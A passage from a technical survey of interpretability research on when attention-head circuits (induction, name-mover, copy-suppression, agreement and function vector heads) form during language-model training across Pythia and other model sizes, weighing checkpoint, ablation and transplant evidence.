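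Size did matter when Xu and colleagues made the model extremely narrow. With its vectors cut from 1,024 numbers to 8, the ordinary two-layer model learned the task very poorly. An ordinary induction circuit has to store the previous token alongside the current one, and such a short vector has little room for both. Even the smallest Pythia models use far longer vectors.

### How well the evidence supports a common date

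The six full-scale models cover a thousandfold range of sizes, so they are the natural test of whether size affects when the phase change happens, but their checkpoints are far apart. In the four smaller models, the checkpoints around the window come at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only the middle one falls inside it. If the 13M model had changed at 2.2 billion tokens and the 810M model at 4.2 billion, the checkpoints could not have shown the difference. In the two largest models, the number of tokens per step increases at some point after step 2,048, which can only widen the gaps.

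These data rule out timing that changes in direct or inverse proportion to model size, which would have put the largest model's phase change a thousand times later or earlier than the smallest one's. They can't rule out a twofold difference. Olsson and colleagues point out that several changes coinciding is less surprising when there are only 15 points in time.

The small models, which have much finer checkpoints, change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat before the main window of 2.5 to 5 billion. This is little evidence that smaller models change sooner, because the two series overlap in size and differ in other ways. The largest small model with MLPs and the 42M full-scale model both have six layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. The full-scale models also trained on an improved version of the data, and some of their heads can attend only to a fixed window of recent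 tokens. Any of these differences could affect the timing.

Something outside the models might also trigger the change in all of them at once. Olsson and colleagues checked the training schedule and found no change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay that matched the window. (Warm-up is the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, and weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero.) The evidence is slightly less clear for the small models. Their warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the learning rate was still rising at the start of their 1-to-3-billion-token window. Their weight decay dropped at about 5 billion tokens, well after the window.

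The text could also be a trigger. All models trained on a given dataset processed the same examples in the same order, so an unusually repetitive stretch would have reached all of them at the same step. Olsson and colleagues found that the small models trained only on books went through the phase change in the same way, which makes it unlikely that a quirk of one dataset caused it. The smeared-key models are further evidence against both triggers, since they changed at a different time from controls with the same schedule and text. A trigger could still have made ordinary models change at more similar times. Separating these possibilities would require several runs of each model with the text in a different order, and Olsson and colleagues had only one run per model.

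### Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

For small models, the evidence that induction heads cause the rise in the in-context learning score is strong. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from these models throughout training while holding the attention weights of the other heads fixed. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

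Removing most of the other heads raised the score. This seems to happen because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. When the removal damages its use of general knowledge, the context has more to contribute, so the score rises even though the model has become worse.

Olsson and colleagues also compared the effect of each ablation with the phase change itself. They measured how the model's loss on 10,000 tokens changed from the start of the window to its end, then checked whether removing a head reversed those changes. Removing an induction head generally did. There were exceptions, including a head in the six-layer attention-only model that developed late in training and was not an induction head. Removing it looked much like undoing the phase change, and they could not explain why.

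These small models also give some evidence that a high prefix-matching score reflects the two-head mechanism. The scores correlated well with a measure, computed directly from the weights, of whether a head's keys use the output of previous-token heads. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns. For a previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. For an induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches prevented most of it, about 65%, and matching two preceding tokens as well as one added another 10%.

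Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head changes the input to later MLPs, which can disrupt them even if the head played no part in the task. Heads that do similar work can also mask each other's importance, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues regard these results as only suggestive about whether induction heads account for *most* in-context learning. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models because the computation required grows faster than model size, since larger models have more heads to remove and each test takes more computation.

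The evidence for large models is therefore mainly correlational. The curves look the same as in small models, and the 13B model contains induction heads that do more than copy. One attends to the matching words in an earlier translation of a sentence. Another works on lists where each line names, for example, a month and an animal, followed by a number for that combination. It places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination, even when the individual words differ. These examples make a wider role plausible but don't show how large it is.

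Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility, which their data cannot exclude, that the window is when models first learn to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and in a large model with many heads, the others might account for more of the improvement. The estimate of when induction heads form would still be correct, but the shared timing would not show that they caused the improvement.

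In 2025, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* presented the main challenge to the stronger claim. It showed across 12 models that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads, and that the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is a poor indicator of that accuracy.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by intervening in training. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the Pile with Pythia's settings, one of them normally. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred together in the context. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the training signal for induction.

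In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads rose suddenly to prefix-matching scores above 0.8 early in training. Only one head in the modified model reached that level, and it rose gradually over 1,800 steps. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, and the modified one with 13.3%. A third model, for which Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so the modified model's low accuracy was due to the type of token left out rather than the number. At this size, the phase change therefore depends on the reward for copying repeated text. Experiments with smeared keys had shown that it also depends on how easily the architecture can copy.

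The modified model still learned from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". When the examples did not contain the right answer, the modified model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, and both began to improve at similar points in training. When the researchers computed the loss difference only on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden jump disappeared from the ordinary model too. The main comparison uses one run of each model, but two more pairs of runs showed similar trends.

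The jump that Olsson and colleagues dated to between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens is therefore mostly a jump in copying. Other forms of in-context learning develop at different times, some much later. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a task that requires combining two rules defined in the prompt, and found that the 7B model of OLMo 2 did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

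## Indirect object, greater-than and agreement circuits across Pythia sizes

As far as the available checkpoints can show, induction heads form at similar token counts in small and large models. But an induction circuit can consist of just two heads, and the timing of circuits with more parts could depend on model size. Tigges and colleagues followed four other tasks through the training of the Pythia models and concluded that models of different sizes learn the tasks, and develop the attention heads that perform them, after similar amounts of text. Their conclusion is right if "similar" means within the same few billion tokens, but on a finer scale the timing differs between sizes, and the largest models are not the fastest.

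### How the sizes were compared

The four tasks are indirect object identification, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns. In the pronoun task, a model should prefer "he" to "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't". Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts each for indirect objects and pronouns, and 200 each for greater-than and agreement. They scored both the indirect object and pronoun tasks by logit difference.

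The study tested behaviour at seven sizes (70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B) and extracted circuits for the sizes up to 2.8B. It scored induction and successor heads in the greater-than circuit, and name-mover and copy-suppression heads in the indirect object circuit.

The score for copy suppression works by elimination. It keeps only the part of a head's output that lowers the logits of words the head attends to, and only for words the model was already likely to predict. It removes everything else the head does, then checks how much the model's predictions change:

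copy-suppression score = 1 − D(only suppression kept) / D(whole head ablated)

Each D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over ordinary web text, that measures how much the predictions differ from the intact model's. A head scores 1 if suppression accounts for its entire effect.

The curves for each type of head show these scores summed over the circuit and normalised. In the workshop version of the paper, Tigges and colleagues instead plotted the single head of each type that develops first. The dates are the same in both versions, so the similarity between model sizes doesn't depend on the summing.

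### Greater-than

In most of the models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens, close to the start of the window that Olsson and colleagues found in Anthropic's models. Performance on the greater-than task rises immediately afterwards, though the delay could be as long as about 2 billion tokens, because Pythia has no checkpoints between 2.1 and 4.2 billion. Successor heads, which help with the task by favouring later years, appear around the same time.

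In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) give a lower limit on when the greater-than circuit forms in three model sizes. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" and replaced the residual stream at "23" with the one from a prompt with a different start year. In the fully trained 160M, 410M and 1B models, this lowered the task score by about 0.7. At step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, it raised the score by between 0.08 and 0.32. The models' stored information about the start year was still making their answers worse, so the finished circuit was not yet in place. The 410M model's accuracy at that step was 55%, slightly better than chance.

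The greater-than dates cover the task as a whole and some of the heads that support it, but not the MLPs, which do most of the comparing in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues had no general tests for what an MLP does like the ones they used for the heads.

### Indirect objects

Name-mover heads appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens across the models, during or just before the rise in performance, and they reach very high copy scores. In Pythia-160M, one name-mover appears after about 4 billion tokens but stops copying names at about 30 billion, and other heads take over. Copy-suppression heads appear over the same period, but how quickly they form and how strong they become vary more from model to model.

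Before the models learn this task, they go through a stage of doing worse than chance. Dahiya and Blondin measured how often a model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest points were:

| Model | Update step | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 31.7% |
| 410M | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 29.3% |
| 1B | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 36.3% |
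| 6.9B | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 32.3% |
| 12B | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 42.0% |

In the example with John and Mary, these early models tend to rank "John" above "Mary". Both names are still unlikely at this stage, and in the 160M model some other word is the most probable on 98.7% of prompts. The 160M model's loss on ordinary text falls throughout, so the dip is not a general setback. Nine more 160M runs from PolyPythias all had the same dip.

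Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two abilities that develop at different times. By the lowest point, some heads already copy the repeated name to the output. The researchers took a set of these heads in the 160M, 410M and 1B models and replaced each head's output at the final word with its average on prompts in which no name occurs twice. The logit difference improved by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 respectively. In a second test, they changed only what the heads read at the first "John", substituting the other name, and the heads' contribution shifted towards that name. Name-movers would behave this way without S-inhibition heads to steer them away from "John".

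Suppression develops later. For each of the three sizes, Dahiya and Blondin identified the head whose removal did the most damage in the fully trained model, then examined that head at earlier checkpoints. In the 160M model, the head's attention to the second "John" rises from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. Its direct effect on the logit for "John" goes from −0.03 to −1.34 over the same interval and reaches −6.22 by the end of training.

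This head (head 9 in layer 8) is the one that Tigges and colleagues list as the helpful copy-suppression head in Pythia-160M, so the date of its formation, between 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, is unusually well supported. In the 410M model, the corresponding head's attention to the second "John" rises from 6% to 72% in the same interval. Its effect on the logit develops more slowly, with about 12% of its final strength at step 3,000, compared with 22% for the 160M model's head. For the 1B model, Dahiya and Blondin report only the lowest point and the end of training, so they can't date its suppressing head more precisely.

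### Agreement and gendered pronouns

MLPs dominate the circuits for both of these tasks, so Tigges and colleagues date the behaviour but no component.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines subject-verb agreement in one run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M. A pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". At steps 256 and 512, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, the 410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and the 1B model had 99.0%. Both sizes therefore learned agreement between steps 512 and 2,000, or between 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

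Yao and colleagues also worked out how the finished 1B model does the task:

1. At the subject, neurons in the MLPs respond to plural nouns and strengthen the record of the noun's number.
2. An attention head near the end of the model carries this record to the last word before the verb.
3. Neurons in the last two layers raise or lower the logits of the singular and plural verbs.

They built a small version of this circuit from ten neurons at the subject, one head and eight neurons at the last word. It scores 78% on necessity, which is the share of the preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the components' outputs with average values. It scores 83% on sufficiency. To measure this, they insert the components' outputs from the plural sentence into the singular one and calculate how far the preference moves towards the plural verb, as a share of the shift that the plural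 sentence itself produces.

The attention heads that carry grammatical number were already working in the 1B model by step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). One head in the last layer scored at least 48% on both measures, and another scored at least 42%. Both heads had almost no effect at step 256, although such scores are unstable when a model can't yet do the task. In each of the ten 410M runs, the leading head scored at least 42% on both measures at step 2,000, and in one run it scored 94%. Attention heads therefore matter more for agreement than their small number in the circuit suggests.

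The agreement circuit takes much longer than the behaviour to reach its final form. At step 2,000, the 1B model needed about 555 neurons at the subject position to score 50% on both measures. It needed 83 at step 5,000 (10.5 billion tokens) and 21 at step 18,000 (38 billion), while its accuracy stayed high. By then, a different head had also become the main carrier. The 410M runs generally followed the same course, starting with 345 to 766 neurons at step 2,000. Dating the circuit by its final components therefore places it many billions of tokens later than dating it by the model's answers.

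*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports a similarly gradual change in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose agreement circuits for different languages grew more alike during pretraining.

No comparable study has established when the mechanism for gendered pronouns forms. The only evidence for that task is the behaviour curves, which show every model larger than 70M parameters learning it at about the same rate.

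### Where the sizes differ

The 70M model, the clearest exception, never learns indirect object identification, and its performance on agreement declines towards the end of training. On each task, the larger models all finish at about the same level.

On the greater-than task, only the models above 160M learn at about the same rate. The smaller ones may differ because they lack the capacity to learn the task quickly.

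The models from 410M to 2.8B learn the indirect object task fastest, while the learning curves of the 6.9B and 12B models look more like that of the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues had expected larger models to learn faster, because earlier research on scaling had found this for some tasks.

The dips that Dahiya and Blondin measured only partly fit this pattern. The 6.9B and 12B models reach their lowest accuracy at step 2,000, like the 160M model and one checkpoint later than the 1B model. But the 410M model, one of the faster learners, also reaches its lowest accuracy at step 2,000. The largest models seem to fall behind mainly as they recover from the dip.

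Size may not be the cause, because the 6.9B and 12B models also have the lowest peak learning rate in the suite, which may slow them down. Tigges and colleagues extracted no circuits for these two models, so their results can't show whether the name-mover heads form late or form on time but lack a signal to direct their attention.

Across the four tasks, Tigges and colleagues found a ceiling on the speed of learning: beyond some size, larger models learn no faster and sometimes learn more slowly. They checked this on harder material with accuracy figures recorded during the original Pythia training runs. The figures cover four sets of multiple-choice questions:

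- SciQ, with 13,679 science exam questions
- PIQA, with about 21,000 questions about everyday physics
- ARC Easy, with 5,197 of the easier questions from a collection of school science exams
- WinoGrande, with 44,000 short problems that are mostly easy for people but often hard for language models

On all four tasks, the rate of learning levelled off as the models grew. This is a weaker result than finding that models of every size learn at the same point in training. Each increase in size speeds up learning less than the one before, so going from a small model to a medium one can still help a good deal. The check also doesn't examine circuits and relies on accuracy, which is a crude measure.

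### What "similar token counts" amounts to

Name-mover heads appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, or about step 1,000 to about step 4,000 on Pythia's schedule. Two models at opposite ends of this range would be three checkpoints apart, and one would have trained on four times as much text as the other before the heads appeared. "Similar" therefore can't mean that the heads appear at the same checkpoint.

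The range looks narrow next to the whole training run because 8 billion tokens is less than 3% of 300 billion. It also looks narrow in the published plots because their horizontal axis is logarithmic. In the workshop paper, the axis for the head scores runs from 10 million to about 300 billion tokens, so a fourfold difference takes up about an eighth of its width.

The 2.8B model has 17.5 times as many parameters as the 160M model. If the amount of text needed to form name-movers grew in proportion to model size, the larger model would need 17.5 times as much, which the results rule out. If it grew with the square root of size, the larger model would need about 4.2 times as much. That is roughly as wide as the observed range of dates, so the width of the range can't exclude a moderate effect of this kind.

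The order in which the models learn to identify indirect objects is better evidence against the square-root rule. The rule predicts that the 160M model would learn this before the 2.8B model, but the 160M model learns it later. The 6.9B and 12B models also don't fit a rule in which larger models always learn faster. On the tasks tested, the effect of size on timing is small compared with the range of sizes and isn't consistently in one direction.

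### Whether the heads cause the improvement

These heads contribute most to performance in each task's circuit, and they appear as performance rises or just before. Tigges and colleagues therefore conclude that the heads are responsible for the models' improvement on the tasks, and that a limit on how fast the heads can form may explain the limit on how fast the models learn.

The first reason is well supported for indirect objects. In the models from 160M to 2.8B, name-mover and copy-suppression heads account for more than 70% of the direct effect that all attention heads have on the logit difference. But Tigges and colleagues measured this only at checkpoints where the circuit already had every type of head, and their plots start at roughly 30 billion tokens. The measurements therefore cover only what the heads do in a working circuit, well after performance first rises.

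Timing alone is weak evidence. Between 2 and 8 billion tokens, induction heads also form, agreement reaches high accuracy, and the loss on ordinary text is still falling quickly, so almost anything a model learns this early would coincide with the formation of name-mover heads. The checkpoints are also 2.1 billion tokens apart, so the claim that a head appears "just before" the improvement may depend on a single checkpoint.

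Successor heads fit the argument less well. Their scores eventually fall, but performance on the greater-than task does not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may be doing the task, each with a larger effect. That is possible, but the successor score would then be a poor guide to how much the model relies on these heads. There is also no curve for S-inhibition heads, which the name-mover heads depend on.

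Dahiya and Blondin tested causation more directly with a transplant. They copied only the suppressing head's weights from the end of training into the same head in the early model, at its lowest point. As a control, they instead transplanted eight heads chosen at random, excluding the suppressing head and the heads that most promoted the correct name.

| Model | Logit difference at lowest point | After transplant | End of training | Share of gap closed | Share closed by eight random heads |
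|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% | −5% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% | 11% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% | 6% |

One head was enough to switch the model's preference from the wrong name to the right one at all three sizes. In the 160M model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. In the 410M model, adding the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name closed 88% of the gap in total.

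Later in training, the head learns where to attend and what to write, rather than just getting stronger. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by 16, the 160M and 410M models stayed below chance.

This transplant is the best evidence that the arrival of particular heads can produce the rise in performance, but it doesn't show that the suppressing head did so during training. The transplanted weights come from step 143,000, while accuracy begins to recover around step 3,000, when the head is much weaker. The finished models still choose the right name on 78% to 99% of prompts without this head, so other components can perform much of the task. A stronger test would be to prevent the head from forming and see whether the model learns the task anyway. Chen and colleagues did this for grammatical attention in BERT, and Şahin and colleagues did something similar for induction.

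The evidence on size is limited because all these models share one architecture and one training recipe, and the circuit analysis covers only models up to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues also chose the tasks partly because small models can do them, and they think it very possible that harder tasks would show different trends. This choice favours finding similar timing across sizes, because it leaves out abilities that only larger models acquire. The 70M model already fails to acquire indirect object identification, so that ability has no formation time shared by all sizes.

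## The order in which heads and circuits appear

The order in which language models learn things varies less between models than the timing does. In models of very different sizes and designs, predictions match the frequencies of single words before they match those of longer sequences. In Pythia, induction heads form long before function vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Some of this order follows from how the parts of a circuit connect, but much of it is only an observed regularity.

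### From word frequency to word sequences

The broadest evidence concerns behaviour rather than circuits. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared language models with much simpler ways of predicting a word. They used all ten sizes of Pythia from 14M to 12B, the PolyPythias reruns, and two sizes of GPT-2 trained on web text. They also trained 18 small models, six each with the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV architectures, the last two of which have no attention heads. In total, they tested 1,418 checkpoints.

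Every model predicted the same 77,999 words, each from a different sentence that did not occur in the training data. Michaelov and colleagues compared the log probability of each word with its n-gram probability, which depends only on the n − 1 words before it. For n = 3, for example:

p(tea | cup of) = count("cup of tea") / count("cup of")

The counts come from the training text. If a sequence never occurs there, the estimate uses a shorter sequence and multiplies the result by 0.4. For n = 1, the n-gram probability is the word's frequency.

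In every model, the correlation with word frequency peaked first, and the correlations with longer n-grams peaked later, up to n = 5. But these measures overlap, because a common word also tends to have a high probability after any given sequence. To separate them, the researchers fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log p(model) = a + b₁ · log p(1-gram) + b₅ · log p(5-gram) + b_s · similarity

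Similarity here means how close the word is in meaning to the words before it, as measured with ready-made word vectors. With all the variables on a common scale, the coefficients go through three phases:

1. The frequency coefficient b₁ rises steeply from about zero to its peak. The similarity coefficient rises too, while b₅ falls slightly below zero.
2. b₁ falls and b₅ rises sharply.
3. The coefficients change more slowly and begin to level off.

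The first phase starts almost immediately. In Pythia models with at least 70 million parameters, the three predictors together explain at least half of the variance in the models' predictions from step 64 (134 million tokens) onwards. The 31M model reaches this level by step 128 and the 14M model by step 256. The fit is best when b₁ peaks, where the predictors explain 86% to 98% of the variance. The researchers trained their own models on 2.1 billion tokens, and all three phases occur within that training.

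All the models went through the phases in the same order, but at different points in training. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. The phases lined up no better across models when measured in tokens instead of steps. The models trained on web text generally entered the phases after fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps covered only a quarter as much text. Small models also stayed closer to word frequency throughout training.

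Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads but go through the same phases, so attention heads can't be the cause. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself be the main cause. This is plausible, because a particular five-word sequence is much rarer than the words in it, so a model needs more text to learn what follows it.

### Where the heads come in

A model can learn common n-grams from its training text without induction heads. An induction head instead uses a sequence that occurred earlier in the same prompt, even if that sequence never occurred in training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed both kinds of learning in a single two-layer transformer with no MLPs and about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile.

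They divided the training run into stages without looking at what the model had learned. At each checkpoint, they estimated the local learning coefficient, which is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss the same. They placed the boundaries where this estimate briefly stopped changing. Only then did they check what had changed within each stage:

| Update steps | Main change |
|---|---|
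| 0 to 900 | Predictions come to match the frequencies of two-token sequences |
| 900 to 6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth and last stage. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages, but they don't claim that transformers in general develop this way.

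The stages also overlap more than the table shows. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. The previous-token heads kept strengthening while the induction heads formed. Even heads of the same type can develop at different times, as *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found for the two induction heads of a two-layer model.

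The evidence from Pythia fits the same sequence. At steps 256 and 512, the 410M and 1B models prefer singular verbs, as expected if they rely on word frequency, since "is" is more common than "are". Induction heads appear at around step 1,000, and circuits that use them come next. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, so it probably relies on induction heads to find the repeated name, and it begins to recover from choosing the wrong name only at around step 3,000.

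### Necessary order and observed order

Components must form in a particular order when one needs another's output to work. The induction circuit is the clearest case, because an induction head has nothing to match until another component has recorded which token came before.

Previous-token heads also come first because they are useful on their own. Predicting the third token of a common three-token sequence requires information about the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head can lower the loss before any induction head exists to use its output.

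Even when one component depends on another, the two can develop together. An induction head needs some signal from a previous-token head, but that signal doesn't have to be at full strength. The measured dates can even come out in reverse order. Xu recorded when models first had at least three induction heads and when they first had at least 30 previous-token heads. OLMo 1B reached the induction milestone at 23 billion tokens and the previous-token milestone at 117 billion. An induction circuit needs only one or two previous-token heads, so these dates don't show that induction worked without them.

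What counts as necessary also depends on the architecture. With smeared keys, even a one-layer model can have induction heads without any previous-token heads.

In the indirect object task, Pythia models learn to copy the repeated name before they learn to suppress it. A suppressing head can attend to the repeated name without the copying heads' output, so it could in principle form first. But lowering a name's logit helps little until something else has raised it too far, so training would probably produce the copying heads first anyway.

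*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar order in the OLMo 2 models, using prompts with recurring labels and prompts where every label occurs only once. The 1B model could copy a recurring label at the first checkpoint tested (21 billion tokens), but only after 315 billion tokens did it learn to withhold a label when none had recurred. The ability to retrieve a label based on the item's class came last.

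A model can also learn a composite task before the simpler tasks it seems to depend on. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 38 composite tasks by chaining simpler ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines forming the gerund with writing in capitals. They dated each task by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold. The composite task emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in three.

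All three cases involved giving the first letter of a word. The model may have solved the composite task another way, or the test of the component may have been hard for an unrelated reason. Either way, when researchers design one task to depend on another, the model's circuits for those tasks need not depend on each other in the same way.

### From induction heads to function vector heads

Of the well-studied types of head in Pythia, induction heads and function vector heads form furthest apart in training. Suppose the prompt is "big: small, hot: cold, tall:", which should continue with "short". At the last colon, an induction head attends to the words that followed the earlier colons, "small" and "cold", and raises their logits, which doesn't help predict "short". A function vector head can attend to the same words, but it adds a representation of the task, giving the opposite, to the residual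 stream. Later layers can then apply this task to "tall".

The example also shows why an induction head could be a good starting point for a function vector head. Its attention pattern is already useful, and only its output has to change. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and found that the heads with the largest effect attended most strongly to the answers in the examples. Some, but not all, of these heads also attended like induction heads on repeated random text.

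To study how the two types develop, Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave every head a function vector score as well as a prefix-matching score. The function vector score takes three steps:

1. Run the model on normal prompts for one task, each with ten examples, and average the head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
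3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

function vector score = p(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

The score is an average over tasks such as naming a country's capital, translating a word and forming the past tense, with 100 prompts per task.

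Yin and Steinhardt applied both scores to seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, at eight checkpoints each. They took the 2% of heads that scored highest on each measure and averaged their scores. In all seven models, induction heads appeared by about step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Function vector heads began to appear at about step 16,000, or 33.6 billion tokens. The induction scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly, while the function vector scores rose slowly until the end of training. Accuracy on few-shot tasks began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards.

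Function vector heads also appear later than induction heads outside Pythia. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports this order in newly trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, some of which started with four layers and grew during training by duplicating existing layers. In the finished 3B models, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

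Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads and found that many function vector heads had started as induction heads. These heads developed the induction pattern at the same time as the other induction heads and almost as strongly, then gradually lost it as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from function vectors to induction. This is partly because no head had a high function vector score early in training, when induction heads were forming, but a head could still have made that change later.

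One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures about this is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, and that the model replaces induction heads once it learns the better mechanism. That would explain why induction heads turn into function vector heads but not the reverse, and why, in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads with low function vector scores hurts few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. The conjecture doesn't explain the function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

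The other conjecture is that a function vector head combines induction with some further mechanism, and that its induction score falls because its attention has to serve several purposes. This would explain why the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, although few are among the top induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads with low induction scores still lowers few-shot accuracy substantially. This objection isn't decisive, because the induction score is measured on repeated random text, and a head that scores low there might still attend to the right places in a few-shot prompt.

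Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to test whether function vector heads need them as precursors. Şahin and colleagues came close to this test when they trained a model with little reward for induction, and the model still learned from examples. This is evidence against the idea that strong induction heads are a necessary first step, but it doesn't rule the idea out because the model did form one strong induction head.

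### How firm the sixteenfold gap is

Eight checkpoints can date either type of head only roughly, but other measurements narrow the range for induction heads. Xu found that in Pythia-1B, the head that ended training with the strongest induction pattern gave the correct position only 3.9 times the baseline attention at step 512. At step 1,000, the strongest induction head at that point reached 125 times the baseline. A date near step 1,000 is therefore well supported, at least for models of that size.

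The function vector scores could have begun to rise at any time after the preceding checkpoint, so their date is less certain. The gap would be less than tenfold only if the scores began to rise before step 10,000.

Part of the gap may also come from a difference in what the two scores measure. The prefix-matching score measures an attention pattern, whereas the function vector score measures a head's causal effect, which depends on later layers being able to use the head's output. A head might therefore encode the task well before step 16,000 without raising its function vector score.

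### Order and dates across model sizes

The following table puts the Pythia dates side by side:

| Event | Update step | Training tokens | Sizes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, 5-grams and similarity explain half the variance in predictions | 64 to 256 | 134 to 537 million | 14M to 12B |
| Induction heads form | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 70M to 6.9B |
| Name-mover heads form | about 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 8 billion | up to 2.8B |
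| Function vector heads appear | from about 16,000 | 33.6 billion | 70M to 6.9B |

The date of any one event differs by at most a factor of four across models, while the dates for induction heads and function vector heads differ by a factor of about sixteen within the same model. For these events, the type of component therefore predicts the date much better than model size does. Circuits also don't all form at a single point in training, even if each type has a fairly stable date.

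The agreement between model sizes on when function vector heads appear is based on only eight checkpoints, so a severalfold difference in timing could have gone unnoticed. The 70M model is also a doubtful case because its function vector scores stay very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop these heads properly.

Liu and colleagues directly compared the order in which models acquire later abilities. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. They ranked the tasks by when each model learned them, then calculated the rank correlation for every pair of models, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The correlation between Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B was 0.79.

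These figures may overstate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learned all share last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks will look similar even if they learned the others in a different order. The correlations also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed accuracy threshold with a given share of each model's own best accuracy. Under that relative threshold, a weak model can count as having learned a task early without ever doing it well.

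Some components take far longer to develop than anything in the Pythia table. Xu found that two OLMo models needed 10 to 20 times as many tokens for attention sinks to make up half of all heads as they needed for induction heads. Retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from elsewhere in a long text, can increase in number even later. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) found about 100 of them in one OLMo 2 run until roughly 2 trillion tokens, after which the number rose about 3.5-fold.

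Size may matter more for abilities that develop this late. After 315 billion tokens, the 1B model in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* still gave a label on 60% of the prompts without a recurring label, and after 839 billion it did so on 13%. The 7B model did so on only 17% after 42 billion. The smaller model therefore needed at least 7.5 times as much text to learn to withhold a label. This compares one ability in one run of each size, and the 7B model was also trained with larger batches, but the difference is larger than any the Pythia studies have found between sizes for induction or name-mover heads.

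## What "the same time" means: tokens, update steps and batch size

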